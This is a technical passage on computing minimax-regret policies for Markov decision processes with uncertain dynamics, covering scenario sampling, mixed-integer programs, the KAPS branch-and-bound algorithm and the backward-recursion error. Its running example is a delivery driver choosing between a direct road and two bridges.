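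### Random samples and the scenario approach

A planner who can only simulate the environment, or who has too many unknowns for a grid, can draw the list of models at random. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed the theory of this method, called the scenario approach, for control engineering in the mid-2000s. The planner puts a probability distribution on the admissible set, draws *N* models independently, and finds the policy whose maximum regret over the sample, *t*, is smallest.

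The main result concerns the violation probability, which *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) defines as the probability that the solution fails for a newly drawn scenario. Here, failing means having a regret above *t*. Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, give the required sample size for a problem that is convex in its *n* decision variables and has a unique solution. With probability at least 1 − β over the sample, the violation probability is at most η if

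$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{N}{i}\eta^{i}(1-\eta)^{N-i}\;\le\;\beta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of fewer than *n* heads in *N* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability η. The planner chooses η and β. A small β keeps the probability of an unrepresentative sample low.

The driver's problem meets the convexity condition, because under fixed dynamics the regret is linear in the probabilities of the routes. Its three decision variables are the regret level *t* and the probabilities of two routes, which determine the probability of the third route. For η = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the smallest sufficient sample is 1,119 models. The driver can then be 99.9% confident that at most 1% of further draws would give a regret above *t*.

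The scenario approach is attractive mainly because the formula does not include the number of unknown parameters. If the three blockage probabilities depended on a hundred weather variables, 1,119 draws would still be enough, whereas a grid over those variables would have too many points to evaluate.

Convexity limits how many samples can determine the solution. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) explains that, by a consequence of Helly's theorem in geometry, there are at most *n* samples whose removal would improve the solution. In the driver's case, at most three of the 1,119 models determine the solution, and the others in effect test it. Without convexity, many more samples may influence the solution. Assif and colleagues note that earlier guarantees for such problems were available only after the planner had drawn the sample and solved the problem, so the planner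 could not use them to choose *N* in advance.

In most MDPs, regret is not convex in the action probabilities of a memoryless policy, because these probabilities multiply along a path. A planner can restore convexity by mixing complete policies, which means choosing one at random at the start and following it throughout. Regret is linear in the probabilities of this choice. If the planner mixes the 100 midpoint policies, *n* is 100, and the formula requires about 13,400 samples for the same η and β.

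Deterministic policies without memory allow a simpler argument, because there are finitely many of them. For any one policy, the probability that its regret exceeds the largest sampled value on more than a fraction η of the distribution is at most (1 − η)^*N*. With *M* policies, the probability that this happens for any of them is at most *M*(1 − η)^*N*. The small drone model has 7⁹⁵ policies, but the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of *M*, so about 19,100 draws are enough, though this bound doesn't address how to find the best policy for that many models.

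Researchers have also applied scenario methods to MDPs whose parameters vary at random between environments. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives scenario guarantees that a single policy will satisfy a formal specification. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, learn an interval model for each sampled environment and bound the risk that the policy misses a stated performance level in a new environment. The planner can accept more risk for a higher performance level.

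### Rare dynamics can be very costly

The scenario guarantee limits how often a randomly drawn model gives higher regret than the maximum calculated from the sample, but not how much higher. Suppose the driver's distribution nearly always produces a model in which bridge 1 is clear and the other two routes are blocked, but once in 2,000 draws produces one in which bridge 1 is blocked and the other two are clear. A sample of 1,119 models has a 57% chance of missing the rare model, in which case the driver always takes bridge 1 and calculates a maximum regret of zero.

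The guarantee holds in this example, since only 0.05% of further draws would give a higher regret. But the provider can choose the rare model instead of drawing at random, and the driver's regret is then one hour.

The same problem arises with continuous distributions, especially when there are many unknowns. Assif and colleagues give an example with a single decision *x* between 0 and 1. Each unknown lies between −1 and 1, and the cost is *xs* − *s*², where *s* is the largest of their absolute values. The true minimax cost is 0, because the adversary can set every unknown to 0. If there are 100 unknowns and the planner draws them uniformly, *s* is almost always close to 1. In a sample of 1,000, there is a 97% chance that every draw has *s* above 0.9, which puts the calculated minimax cost below −0.81. The answer is badly wrong even though the problem is convex and the sample is large for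 two variables. If the distribution gives some region zero probability, the planner will never find a worst case there, however many samples it draws.

*Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* (2022) confirms that limits on the violation probability do not by themselves bound the optimal value of the full robust problem. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues obtain such a bound by also assuming that the objective changes smoothly with the unknowns and that the distribution gives at least a certain probability to the neighbourhood of every admissible model.

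The driver's problem satisfies both if the blockage probabilities are drawn from a uniform distribution on the cube. If each probability changes by at most *r*, the regret of any mixture changes by at most 2.2*r* hours. To limit the error to 0.1 hours, the sample has to include a point from every neighbourhood of radius 1/22. At a corner of the cube, such a neighbourhood has probability (1/22)³, or about 1 in 10,600. With η set to that value and β still at 0.001, the driver needs about 120,000 samples. A regular grid with 11 points per unknown gives the same accuracy with 1,331 models and no risk of an unlucky sample, and the eight corners alone give the exact answer.

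Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues note that the number of samples in this stronger result grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Random sampling therefore avoids the exponential growth of a grid only if the planner accepts a weaker guarantee. That may be reasonable when the dynamics come from the sampling distribution, as when a clinic treats patients from the population it sampled, but it is much harder to justify when the distribution is only a convenient way to generate examples. For control problems with established worst-case methods, *Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization* (2012) recommends those methods over the scenario approach, especially if a deterministic guarantee is critical.

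### Choosing models with different best policies

Large samples also make the planning problem slower to solve. The mixed-integer solver that Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues developed for finite lists can handle only a limited number of models, so they draw more models than they need and keep a varied selection. In *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2013), they measure variety by how much the models' optimal policies disagree.

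They first compute the optimal policy for every model in the pool, which is easy because the dynamics of each are known. For any selection of models, let *p* be the fraction whose optimal policy takes action *a* in state *s* at time *t*. The group scores the selection by its total entropy,

$$-\sum_{t,s,a}\big[p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

which is zero when all the optimal policies agree. The greedy rule builds up the selection one model at a time, always adding the one that gives the highest score.

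Suppose the driver has selected one model in which bridge 1 is the best route and one in which bridge 2 is best. Together they score 1.39. Adding a model in which the direct road is best would raise the score to 1.91, while adding another in which bridge 1 is best would lower it to 1.27. The rule therefore picks the direct-road model. The driver then has one model for each route, as in the list that solved the problem exactly.

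In NeurIPS's published reviews of the 2013 paper, one reviewer asked why entropy was a suitable measure of distance. Ahmed and colleagues replied that they regard two models as far apart if their optimal policies differ, and that entropy is high in that case. This explains the formula but does not connect it to regret. Suppose bridge 2 is best in two models. In the first, bridge 1 is certain to be blocked and bridge 2 is certain to be clear, so a driver who always takes bridge 1 loses an hour. In the second, the blockage probabilities are 0.31 and 0.30, so the same driver loses 0.01 hours on average. The rule treats the two models as equivalent. It also gives a disagreement between optimal policies the same weight whether it occurs at the start or in a state that the planner almost never reaches.

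The group tested the rule on disaster-rescue maps, 4×4 grids on which the positions of obstacles and rewards varied. They selected between 5 and 25 maps from a pool of 250, either greedily or at random, and computed a low-regret policy for the selection. They then compared the policy's maximum regret on the selected maps with that on all 250. With 15 greedily chosen maps, the difference was less than 10%. Random selection needed more maps to reach the same difference, and its results varied more.

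By the subset inequality, the minimax regret for the 250 maps lies between the minimax regret for the 15 and the policy's maximum regret on the 250. If we ignore the solver's small approximation errors, the policy's maximum regret is therefore within roughly 10% of the best possible for the pool.

But the group chose the 15 maps from the same 250 they used for the comparison, so the test included no new maps. One random generator produced all 250, so the test gives no information about maps that the generator rarely or never produces. The 4×4 grid also has only 16 states. In their 2017 paper, Ahmed and colleagues used 15 greedily chosen samples to compare planning algorithms on grids of up to 100 states. They mention similar tests of the sample size for the other algorithms, but the sample-size results they plot are for a 4×4 grid.

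The group also solved the problem for several separate samples and compared the average minimax regret with the regret of a chosen policy on a larger sample. With 15 models in each sample, the estimated gap was below 0.1. This check has a similar weakness, because a damaging map that appears in none of the samples affects neither figure.

Later evidence on the greedy rule is scarce. In 2026, Lutz and colleagues reran the 2013 solver on a range of problems, including disaster rescue, but each problem had only 5 to 20 models and they used them all, so their results do not test the rule. It remains a plausible way to shorten a list, but its experimental support comes mainly from small grids and from the group that proposed it.

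## Computing a policy for a finite set of dynamics

With a finite list of models, the maximum regret of any one policy is easy to compute, but finding the policy with the smallest maximum regret is much harder. A rescue map with 31 squares to plan for and eight directions of movement from each has about 10²⁸ deterministic policies.

### Why a short list can still be hard

Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three terms in each clause has a satisfying assignment. Their example has two clauses:

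(*a* or *b* or *c*) and (not *a* or not *b* or *d*).

The construction has one MDP per clause. The MDPs share the same states, one for each variable plus "satisfied" and "unsatisfied". At a variable's state, the planner chooses true or false. If this makes a term of the MDP's clause true, the process moves to "satisfied" and gives a reward of 1. Otherwise it moves to the next variable, or to "unsatisfied" after the last one. The planner must use the same policy in every MDP, so each variable has the same truth value in all of them.

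| Policy | Path in the first MDP | Path in the second MDP | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* true, *c* and *d* false | *a*, satisfied | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, unsatisfied | 1 |
| *a* true, the rest false | *a*, satisfied | *a*, *b*, satisfied | 0 |

Any single clause is easy to satisfy, so the best value in each MDP is 1. A policy therefore has a regret of 0 in the MDPs whose clauses it satisfies and 1 in the others. Some policy has a maximum regret of zero exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses gives only *m* MDPs with *n* + 2 states each, so a fast method for finding minimax-regret policies would also solve 3-SAT quickly. (With discounting, success at the *i*-th variable has to pay γ^−(*i*−1), so that early and late successes are worth the same at the start.)

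Finding an approximate answer can be just as hard. In this construction, the minimax regret over deterministic policies is either 0 or 1, so an algorithm that always came within 0.4 of it would solve 3-SAT. Memory does not help, because the history before the process ends contains only the planner's own choices. Randomising does not help to reach zero regret either, because every assignment the policy might produce would have to satisfy the formula.

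### A linear program over a short list of plans

The problem is easy if the planner is willing to choose at random from a short list of complete plans. Let *y*ⱼ be the probability of plan πⱼ and *R*(πⱼ, *u*ᵢ) its regret under model *u*ᵢ. The planner computes these regrets in advance and then solves

$$\min_{y,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j y_j R(\pi_j,u_i)\le t\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_j y_j=1,\qquad y_j\ge 0.$$

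For the delivery driver, take the three models in which exactly one route is clear and the other two are certain to be blocked. With *y*₀ for the direct road and *y*₁ and *y*₂ for the bridges, the constraints are:

- 1.2*y*₀ + *y*₁ ≤ *t* when only bridge 2 is clear
- 1.2*y*₀ + *y*₂ ≤ *t* when only bridge 1 is clear
- *y*₁ + *y*₂ ≤ *t* when only the direct road is clear.

Setting all three equal to *t* gives *y*₁ = *y*₂ = 1.2*y*₀. The probabilities must add up to 1, so *y*₀ = 5/17, *y*₁ = *y*₂ = 6/17 and *t* = 12/17 of an hour, the solution found earlier.

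A linear-programming solver also returns a weight for each model's constraint, here 5/17, 5/17 and 7/17. These weights are called the least favourable prior. If the provider picks the models with these probabilities, every route has an average regret of 12/17, so no mixture of routes can do better. The solver can always find an optimal mixture that uses no more plans than there are models.

This method suits a planner who has an obvious set of candidate plans or is willing to mix the optimal policies for the individual models. The result is optimal only among mixtures of the listed plans, and listing every deterministic policy would give the program far too many variables.

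This difficulty can be avoided when only costs are uncertain. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Mastin, Jaillet and Chin, 2014) studies problems such as finding the shortest path through a network. Its program has a probability for each road instead of each path, which is enough to calculate the expected cost under every scenario. The paper proves that minimising maximum regret with randomisation takes polynomial time whenever solving the problem with known costs does. Without randomisation, minimising maximum regret is NP-hard for most of these problems.

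The same idea works for MDPs in which only the rewards vary, with action frequencies as the unknowns. It fails when the dynamics vary, because the same policy then produces different action frequencies in different models.

Averaging the models' transition probabilities does not help either. Suppose a route passes two gates that are both open in one model and both shut in the other. The route succeeds in half the models, but in the averaged MDP each gate is open independently with probability one half, so the route succeeds only a quarter of the time. *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models* (Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2021) cites a result that even finding the deterministic policy with the best weighted average value over a list of models is NP-hard.

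### The mixed-integer program

Ahmed and colleagues search over all policies at once by making the policy itself an unknown in the optimisation. Let π(*s*,*a*) be the probability of action *a* in state *s*, let *v*ᵢ(*s*,*a*) be the value of taking that action under model *i* and following the policy afterwards, and let *V*ᵢ^* be the best value for model *i*. Leaving out the time index, the program minimises *t* subject to

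$$t\ge V_i^*-v_i(s_{\text{start}}),\qquad v_i(s)=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,v_i(s,a),$$

$$v_i(s,a)=R_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_i(s,a,s')\,v_i(s').$$

The difficulty is the product π(*s*,*a*)*v*ᵢ(*s*,*a*), because the solver has to find both factors. If the policy is deterministic, π(*s*,*a*) is either 0 or 1, and the four linear inequalities used earlier to select a corner reproduce the product exactly. Steimle and colleagues need only one inequality per action:

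$$v_i(s)\le v_i(s,a)+M\,(1-\pi(s,a)).$$

The large constant *M* again ensures that the inequality has no effect for actions not chosen, so only the chosen action's value limits the state's value. An upper limit is enough because higher values reduce regret, so setting values below the limit can't improve the solution.

The large constant makes it hard to prove that a solution is optimal. To obtain a lower bound on regret, solvers temporarily allow fractions in place of 0 and 1. If two actions each have π(*s*,*a*) = ½, both inequalities have a slack of *M*/2. The solver can then give the state a value that no policy achieves, which makes the lower bound on regret very loose.

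For randomised policies, both factors are continuous. Ahmed and colleagues write the product as a difference of squares,

$$\pi v=\Big(\frac{v+\pi}{2}\Big)^2-\Big(\frac{v-\pi}{2}\Big)^2,$$

and replace each square with straight lines between chosen breakpoints. For example, an action with probability 0.5 and value 2.5 should contribute 1.25. The two squares are 1.5² = 2.25 and 1² = 1. With breakpoints at the whole numbers, the line from 1² to 2² gives 2.5 in place of 2.25, so the program records a contribution of 1.5.

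More breakpoints reduce the error but add variables. If the squares of neighbouring breakpoints differ by ε, the error in regret over *H* steps is at most

$$\frac{|A|\,\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma^{H-1})}{4(1-\gamma)},$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and a long horizon, an error of at most 0.1 requires ε = 0.01. If values run up to 10, that means about 3,000 intervals. In their 2013 experiments, Ahmed and colleagues used three to six breakpoints, so the results are better evidence for the approximation than the bound is.

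The group also shrinks the program by removing actions. It can remove an action if there is a single other action whose worst possible value is at least as high as the first action's best possible value in every model. An action that isn't the best in any model may still be needed. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 0 under one model and 0 and 10 under the other, and a third is worth 8 under both. The third is never the best, but its maximum regret is 2, compared with 10 for each of the others.

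The mixed-integer program is most useful for small problems in which the planner needs an exact deterministic policy, or needs a good randomised policy and has no list of plans to start from. Its size grows with the numbers of models, states and actions, and for larger problems Ahmed and colleagues looked for a quantity that takes less computation to minimise.

### Cumulative myopic regret

One substitute compares each action with the highest immediate reward available in the same state. Cumulative myopic regret is the expected discounted sum of these differences along the policy's own path:

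$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\max_a R(s_t,a)-R(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The planner minimises the largest such sum over the models. If the uncertainty at each state and time step is independent of the uncertainty at the others, dynamic programming can do this by solving one small linear program per state and time step. If the uncertainty is linked, as when each model is a complete map, the planner needs a mixed-integer program again, and the substitute loses its computational advantage.

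Cumulative myopic regret ignores rewards that take more than one step to reach. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with three cells in a row and a planner that starts in the first and has three time steps. The third cell gives a reward of 1 under one model and 2 under the other, and the first two cells give none. Staying in the first cell has a cumulative myopic regret of zero, because no action there brings an immediate reward. Its maximum regret is 2, because the planner could have reached the third cell by the last time step. Moving right also has a cumulative myopic regret of zero, so a planner that minimizes this measure has no reason to move.

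Cumulative myopic regret can also overstate true regret. For example, refusing an immediate reward of 10 that leads to a later loss of 100 is the right choice, but it counts as a myopic regret of 10. Ahmed and colleagues stated in 2013 that cumulative myopic regret never exceeds true regret, but in 2017 they wrote that it can be too high or too low. The two are equal if the best immediate reward is the same in every state.

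### One-step regret

The other substitute uses the true regret but requires only a local optimum. A policy is optimal for one-step regret if changing it at any single time step cannot reduce its maximum regret.

The computation is much easier if the planner changes the policy at only one time step, τ. The probability of being in each state at τ depends only on earlier decisions, and the value of each action at τ depends only on later ones. These decisions are fixed, so both quantities are known. The policy's value under each model is then linear in the action probabilities at τ, and a linear program finds the best change. The algorithm starts from a random policy and works backwards through the time steps, making this change at each one. It then updates the state probabilities and repeats until the improvement is negligible.

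A local optimum can still be poor. In the three-cell example, "always stay" is also one-step optimal, because reaching the third cell requires moving right at two different times, and changing the action at only one of those times gains nothing. A random starting policy that sometimes moves right avoids this problem, because each change then increases the chance of reaching the reward.

The starting policy mattered little in practice. Across 500 starting policies on rescue maps, the standard deviation of the final regret was at most a few hundredths. Ahmed and colleagues planned for 15 maps at a time, allowed about an hour, and measured the maximum regret on 250 maps.

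| Method | Regret, 16 squares | Time | Regret, 100 squares | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-step regret | 1.88 | 5 s | 1.41 | 5.5 min |
| mixed-integer program, randomised | 1.96 | 27 min | 1.43 | 1 hour |
| mixed-integer program, deterministic | 2.02 | 48 min | 1.53 | 1 hour |
| cumulative myopic regret | 2.15 | 14 min | 1.44 | 1 hour |

Regret differs only slightly on the larger map, and the main gain is in time. The one-step method can outperform an exact deterministic program because it allows randomised policies and because the test included maps that neither method had planned for.

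Cumulative myopic regret did better on an inventory problem with independent uncertainty in demand. For the largest inventory, dynamic programming took 24 seconds and reached a regret of 1.87. The one-step method took about two minutes and reached 1.76, while the randomised mixed-integer program was still at 2.01 after an hour. Cumulative myopic regret is therefore a reasonable choice when demand or rewards vary independently and speed matters, but it is risky when rewards are far from the start.

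### Branch and bound

Unlike either substitute, branch-and-bound methods can prove that their policy is optimal, and they do not need the large constants of the mixed-integer program. They divide the policies into groups, calculate a lower bound on the regret of the policies in each group, and discard the group if that bound is no lower than the regret of a policy already found.

Steimle and colleagues developed such a search over deterministic policies for problems with a fixed number of time steps. The search starts with a separate optimal policy for each model, then forces the models to agree on an action in one state after another. In the worst case, its running time grows linearly with the number of models but exponentially with the number of states and time steps. *Policy-based branch-and-bound for infinite-horizon Multi-model Markov decision processes* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton,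 2021) extended the method to problems without a final time step. In both papers, the search outperformed mixed-integer programming on larger problems. The main objective was the weighted average value, but Steimle and colleagues note that the method also works for minimax regret.

KAPS, the 2026 algorithm of Lutz and colleagues, applies this approach to minimax regret. At each stage it has a group *N* of policies, defined by actions that they must or must not take in certain states. Its lower bound is

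$$\max_i\big[V_i^*-V_{i,N}^*\big],$$

where *V*ᵢ,ₙ^* is the best value for model *i* within the group. This bound is optimistic because each model may use a different policy from the group, whereas the planner needs one policy for all of them.

KAPS obtains a good policy early by averaging the models' rewards and transition probabilities and finding the optimal policy for the resulting MDP. The two-gate example shows that this policy can be misleading, but KAPS uses it only as a starting guess. It then picks the undecided state that this policy visits most and splits the group into policies that take the guessed action there and policies that do not.

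In the driver example, each route is blocked in two of the three models, so the averaged model gives an expected delay of 0.8 hours on the direct road and 0.67 on either bridge. Suppose KAPS picks bridge 1, which has a maximum regret of 1 hour. It then computes a lower bound on the maximum regret of the policies that avoid bridge 1. In the model where only bridge 1 is clear, the best of these policies takes bridge 2 and loses an hour, so the lower bound is 1 hour. This proves that no single route has a maximum regret below 1 hour, and KAPS can stop without calculating the maximum regret of the other two routes.

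The search can still take exponential time. In the MDPs built from a logical formula, the lower bound stays at zero until the fixed choices make every term of some clause false, so KAPS may have to explore a large part of the tree before it can discard anything.

### A five-minute comparison

Lutz and colleagues tested KAPS and five other methods on 13 problems with 5 to 20 models and 6 to 501 states, allowing five minutes for each. The problems included maintenance scheduling, taxi driving, crossing a frozen lake and disaster rescue. The table gives the maximum regret on the two rescue problems.

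| Method | Regret, 32 squares, 12 maps | Time (s) | Regret, 100 squares, 20 maps | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| optimal policy for the averaged model | 0.58 | under 1 | 3.33 | under 1 |
| best of the policies optimal for one map | 0.49 | under 1 | 1.58 | under 1 |
| cumulative myopic regret | 0.87 | 300 | 3.56 | 300 |
| recursive method of Rigter and colleagues | 0.57 | 16 | 1.18 | 169 |
| mixed-integer program | 0.56 | 300 | 9.28 | 300 |
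| KAPS | 0.34 | 1 | 1.06 | 300 |

On the smaller problem, KAPS proved within a second that a regret of 0.34 was optimal. The mixed-integer program had a regret of 45.1 after one second and 4.53 after 20 seconds, and it had no useful lower bound after five minutes. Its final policy, with a regret of 0.56, was not much worse in practical terms, because the difference is less than half the cost of an ordinary move, which is 0.5. On the larger problem, KAPS ran out of time with a 14.2% gap between its lower bound and the regret of its best policy.

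KAPS had the lowest regret on 11 of the 13 problems. On the other two, both frozen lakes, the mixed-integer program's regret was lower by 0.01. KAPS tied with at least one other method on eight of the 11, and was strictly better than every other method only on the two rescue problems and the taxi problem. Its advantage was clearer in proving optimality, which it did on nine problems, compared with three for the mixed-integer program. The remaining methods cannot prove optimality.

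The 2026 comparison does not include one-step regret, the method that did best in the experiments of Ahmed and colleagues. One-step regret relies on changing the policy at only one time step, whereas all the policies in the comparison use the same rule at every time step. It is therefore unknown how KAPS would compare with one-step regret on problems with a fixed horizon.

### Preparing more than one policy

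KAPS can also prepare *k* policies for a planner who will learn the true model just before setting out. To do this, it must group the models that will share a policy and compute a policy for each group. Twelve maps can be split into two groups in 2,047 ways, so KAPS runs a second branch-and-bound search over the groupings.

This outer search assigns one model at a time, starting with those that are hardest to combine with some other model. If sharing a policy between two models gives high regret, KAPS can discard every grouping that puts them together, because adding models never lowers the minimax regret. Given enough time, KAPS finds the best set of *k* policies, which clustered portfolios do not guarantee.

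Using two policies instead of one eliminated regret on the power-management problem and the smallest frozen lake, and reduced it substantially on the other problems. Adding more policies helped less. With two policies, KAPS solved maintenance problems with up to 501 states, or up to 100 models, to proven optimality within about 100 seconds. The models in those tests differed only in the costs of repair and replacement, so the results are weaker evidence about problems with uncertain dynamics.

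### The cost of a single deterministic policy

KAPS considers only deterministic, memoryless policies. On the benchmarks, small sets of deterministic policies have low regret. This is a reasonable defence of excluding randomized policies when the planner can choose from the set after learning the true model, but not when a single policy has to serve every model.

The smallest frozen lake has seven possible layouts of holes in the ice, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The best deterministic policy has a maximum regret of 1.00, so in at least one layout it almost never reaches the goal although another policy almost always would. Yet two prepared policies are enough for zero regret, because one or the other is optimal in every layout. A planner who doesn't know the layout could flip a coin between these two at the start and get at least half the best possible value, so the maximum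 regret would be at most 0.5.

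## Planning by backward recursion, and the error it makes

Mixed-integer programs and branch-and-bound search over whole policies, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Robust dynamic programming avoids this for maximin by working backwards from the goal one state at a time. In 2021, Rigter and colleagues published a way to calculate regret backwards too, and stated that it gives the exact minimax-regret policy for rectangular sets. Rigter (2022) reports in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that they later found this statement to be wrong. The method is still useful as an approximation.

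### Regret as a sum of shortfalls

The method applies to problems in which the planner pays a cost at each step until it reaches a goal. Take a single model with known dynamics, and let *V*^*(*s*) be the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state *s*. Action *a* has an expected immediate cost *C*(*s*,*a*) and leads to state *s*′ with probability *T*(*s*,*a*,*s*′). A planner who takes *a* once and acts optimally afterwards pays more than the optimum by

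$$G(s,a)=C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

This shortfall is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The regret of a policy π is the expected sum of the shortfalls along its path, so it satisfies

$$\text{reg}(s)=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\Big[G(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\text{reg}(s')\Big],$$

with a regret of zero at the goal.

This follows from adding up the shortfalls along a path *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The first contributes *V*^*(*s*₁) − *V*^*(*s*₀) and the second *V*^*(*s*₂) − *V*^*(*s*₁), so the intermediate values cancel. *V*^* is zero at the goal, which leaves only −*V*^*(*s*₀) and the costs. In expectation, the sum is the policy's cost minus the best possible cost, which is its regret. The proof requires a policy that reaches the goal with probability 1.

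Suppose the delivery driver's blockage probabilities are *q*₀ = 0.1 for the direct road, *q*₁ = 0.3 for bridge 1 and *q*₂ = 0.8 for bridge 2. The best expected delay is 0.3 hours from the junction and 0.12 hours from the depot, where the direct road is best. A driver who goes to the junction and takes bridge 2 has these shortfalls:

- at the depot, 0.3 − 0.12 = 0.18 hours
- at the junction, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 hours.

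The total is 0.68 hours, which equals the plan's delay of 0.8 minus the best delay of 0.12. The first line adds the junction's best delay, 0.3, and the second subtracts it.

These shortfalls take later rewards into account, unlike cumulative myopic regret. In the earlier example with three cells and three time steps, staying in the first cell at the first step has a shortfall of 1 or 2, depending on the model, because the planner can no longer reach the reward in time.

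### A provider who chooses at every step

To plan for a list of models, Rigter and colleagues first compute the optimal values *V*ᵢ^* for each model *i*. They then work backwards with

$$\text{reg}(s)=\min_a\max_i\Big[G_i(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T_i(s,a,s')\,\text{reg}(s')\Big].$$

The provider picks the model that maximizes the expression in brackets, and it may pick a different model at the next step. The algorithm starts with a regret of zero at every state and repeats the calculation until the regret values converge.

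The original argument for exactness was that, in a rectangular set, a provider who chooses step by step has no more power than one who fixes everything in advance.

Backward recursion works for maximin because an action's cost and transition probabilities depend only on the model chosen for that step. The shortfall *G*ᵢ(*s*,*a*) also depends on the dynamics of every later step, because it contains the optimal values at *s* and at the next states. When the provider picks a model for one step, it also picks a benchmark for the rest of the journey, and it can use a different benchmark once the planner gets there.

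### The error in the delivery problem

Rigter explains the error algebraically, and the delivery problem gives a numerical example. Suppose each of the three roads is either certain to be blocked or certain to be clear, in any combination. This gives a list of eight models that is also a rectangular set. Suppose also that the driver must choose a single route without randomising.

The calculation starts at the junction. The shortfall of bridge 1 is *q*₁ − min(*q*₁, *q*₂), which reaches its maximum of 1 hour when bridge 1 is blocked and bridge 2 is clear. The same holds for bridge 2 with the roles reversed, so reg(junction) = 1.

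At the depot, the direct road has a shortfall of 1.2*q*₀ − min(1.2*q*₀, *q*₁, *q*₂). This is largest, at 1.2 hours, when the road is blocked and at least one bridge is clear. The driver has no further decisions after taking the road, so the road's total is also 1.2 hours.

Going to the junction causes no immediate delay, so its shortfall is the difference between the best delays from the two places:

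$$\min(q_1,q_2)-\min(1.2q_0,q_1,q_2).$$

This difference is largest when the direct road is clear and both bridges are blocked, which gives 1 − 0 = 1 hour. The recursion then adds reg(junction), for a total of 2 hours.

| Plan | Largest shortfall at the depot | Largest shortfall at the junction | Recursion's total | True maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct road | 1.2 | none | 1.2 | 1.2 |
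| junction, then a bridge | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The recursion therefore selects the direct road, although either bridge has a maximum regret that is 12 minutes lower. It also assigns the bridges a regret of 2 hours, which is impossible because a driver who crosses a bridge is never delayed by more than 1 hour.

The two shortfalls in the second row come from different models. At the depot, the provider blocks both bridges, so the best delay from the junction is 1 hour. At the junction, it clears one of them, so the best delay from there is zero. If the provider had to keep to one model, the sum for bridge 1 would be

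$$\big[\min(q_1,q_2)-\min(1.2q_0,q_1,q_2)\big]+\big[q_1-\min(q_1,q_2)\big].$$

The two min(*q*₁, *q*₂) terms cancel and leave the true regret, which is at most 1. When the provider switches models, the first of these terms is 1 and the second is 0, so they no longer cancel and the total is an hour too high.

Rigter's correction describes the same mismatch in general terms. The recursion takes the optimal values at the next states from the model chosen for the current step, but they should come from the dynamics that apply from then on. Using the right values requires a more complicated recursion. At the junction, the best delay can be 1 hour, or the regret of bridge 1 can be 1 hour, but not both at once. A correct recursion would have to record which combinations of the two are possible at each state, whereas the existing one stores only the largest regret.

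Ahmed and colleagues had already reported in 2017 that they could not exploit independence between states when minimising true regret, although they could for cumulative myopic regret. The myopic shortfall depends only on the rewards available in the current state, so it doesn't change with the provider's later choices. In the delivery problem, the myopic method selects the right route. Driving to the junction is free, so its myopic shortfall is zero and the bridges have a total shortfall of 1, compared with 1.2 for the direct road.

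Rigter also cites the NP-hardness of computing a policy's maximum regret as a reason not to expect a fast exact method for rectangular sets. The hardness results, including the newer ones in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, do not by themselves refute the original statement. They concern running time relative to the length of a short description of the set, such as a range for each unknown probability. The recursion needs a list of complete models, and *m* independent probabilities with two possible values each give 2^*m* of them. An exact algorithm could be fast relative to the length of this list and still take exponential time relative to the short description, which would not contradict the theorems. Showing that this recursion is not exact requires the algebra or a counterexample like the delivery problem.

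### A valid upper bound

The recursion never understates a policy's maximum regret over the listed models, because a provider who may switch models can also keep the same one throughout, and the shortfalls then add up to the true regret under that model. The driver's regret on the direct road is therefore guaranteed to be at most 1.2 hours under any listed model, though the driver could have had a lower guarantee.

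Rigter and colleagues also bound the size of the overstatement. For a policy that takes at most *H* steps on average to reach the goal, whatever the provider does, it is at most

$$\big(\delta_C+2\delta_V+2\delta_T C_{\max}H\big)H.$$

Here δ_C, δ_V and δ_T are the largest differences between any two models in, respectively, an action's expected cost, the optimal values and the transition probabilities (measured as half the L1 distance). *C*_max is the largest expected cost of one action. The bound shows that the recursion is accurate when the models are similar, but the bound is very loose when they are not. For the bridge route, with separate final states for arriving on time and arriving late, *H* is 2, δ_C and *C*_max are 1.2, and δ_V and δ_T are 1. The bound is then 16 hours, while the actual error is 1 hour.

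### Holding the model fixed for several steps

A more practical way to reduce the error is to let the provider switch models only every *n* steps. The planner then chooses a plan for each block of *n* steps (called an option in reinforcement learning) instead of a single action. Within a block, the benchmark values cancel as they should, and a mismatch can occur only at the boundaries between blocks.

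With *n* = 2, one block covers the driver's whole trip, so the recursion compares the true maximum regrets, 1.2 for the direct road and 1 for a bridge, and selects a bridge.

Randomising also reduces the error in this problem, but does not remove it. With *n* = 1, the driver can flip a coin at the junction, which lowers the regret there to 0.5. Let *y* be the probability of taking the direct road from the depot. The provider's best choices are to clear only the direct road, for a total of 1.5(1 − *y*), or to block it and clear a bridge, for a total of 1.2*y* + 0.5(1 − *y*). The two totals are equal at *y* = 5/11.

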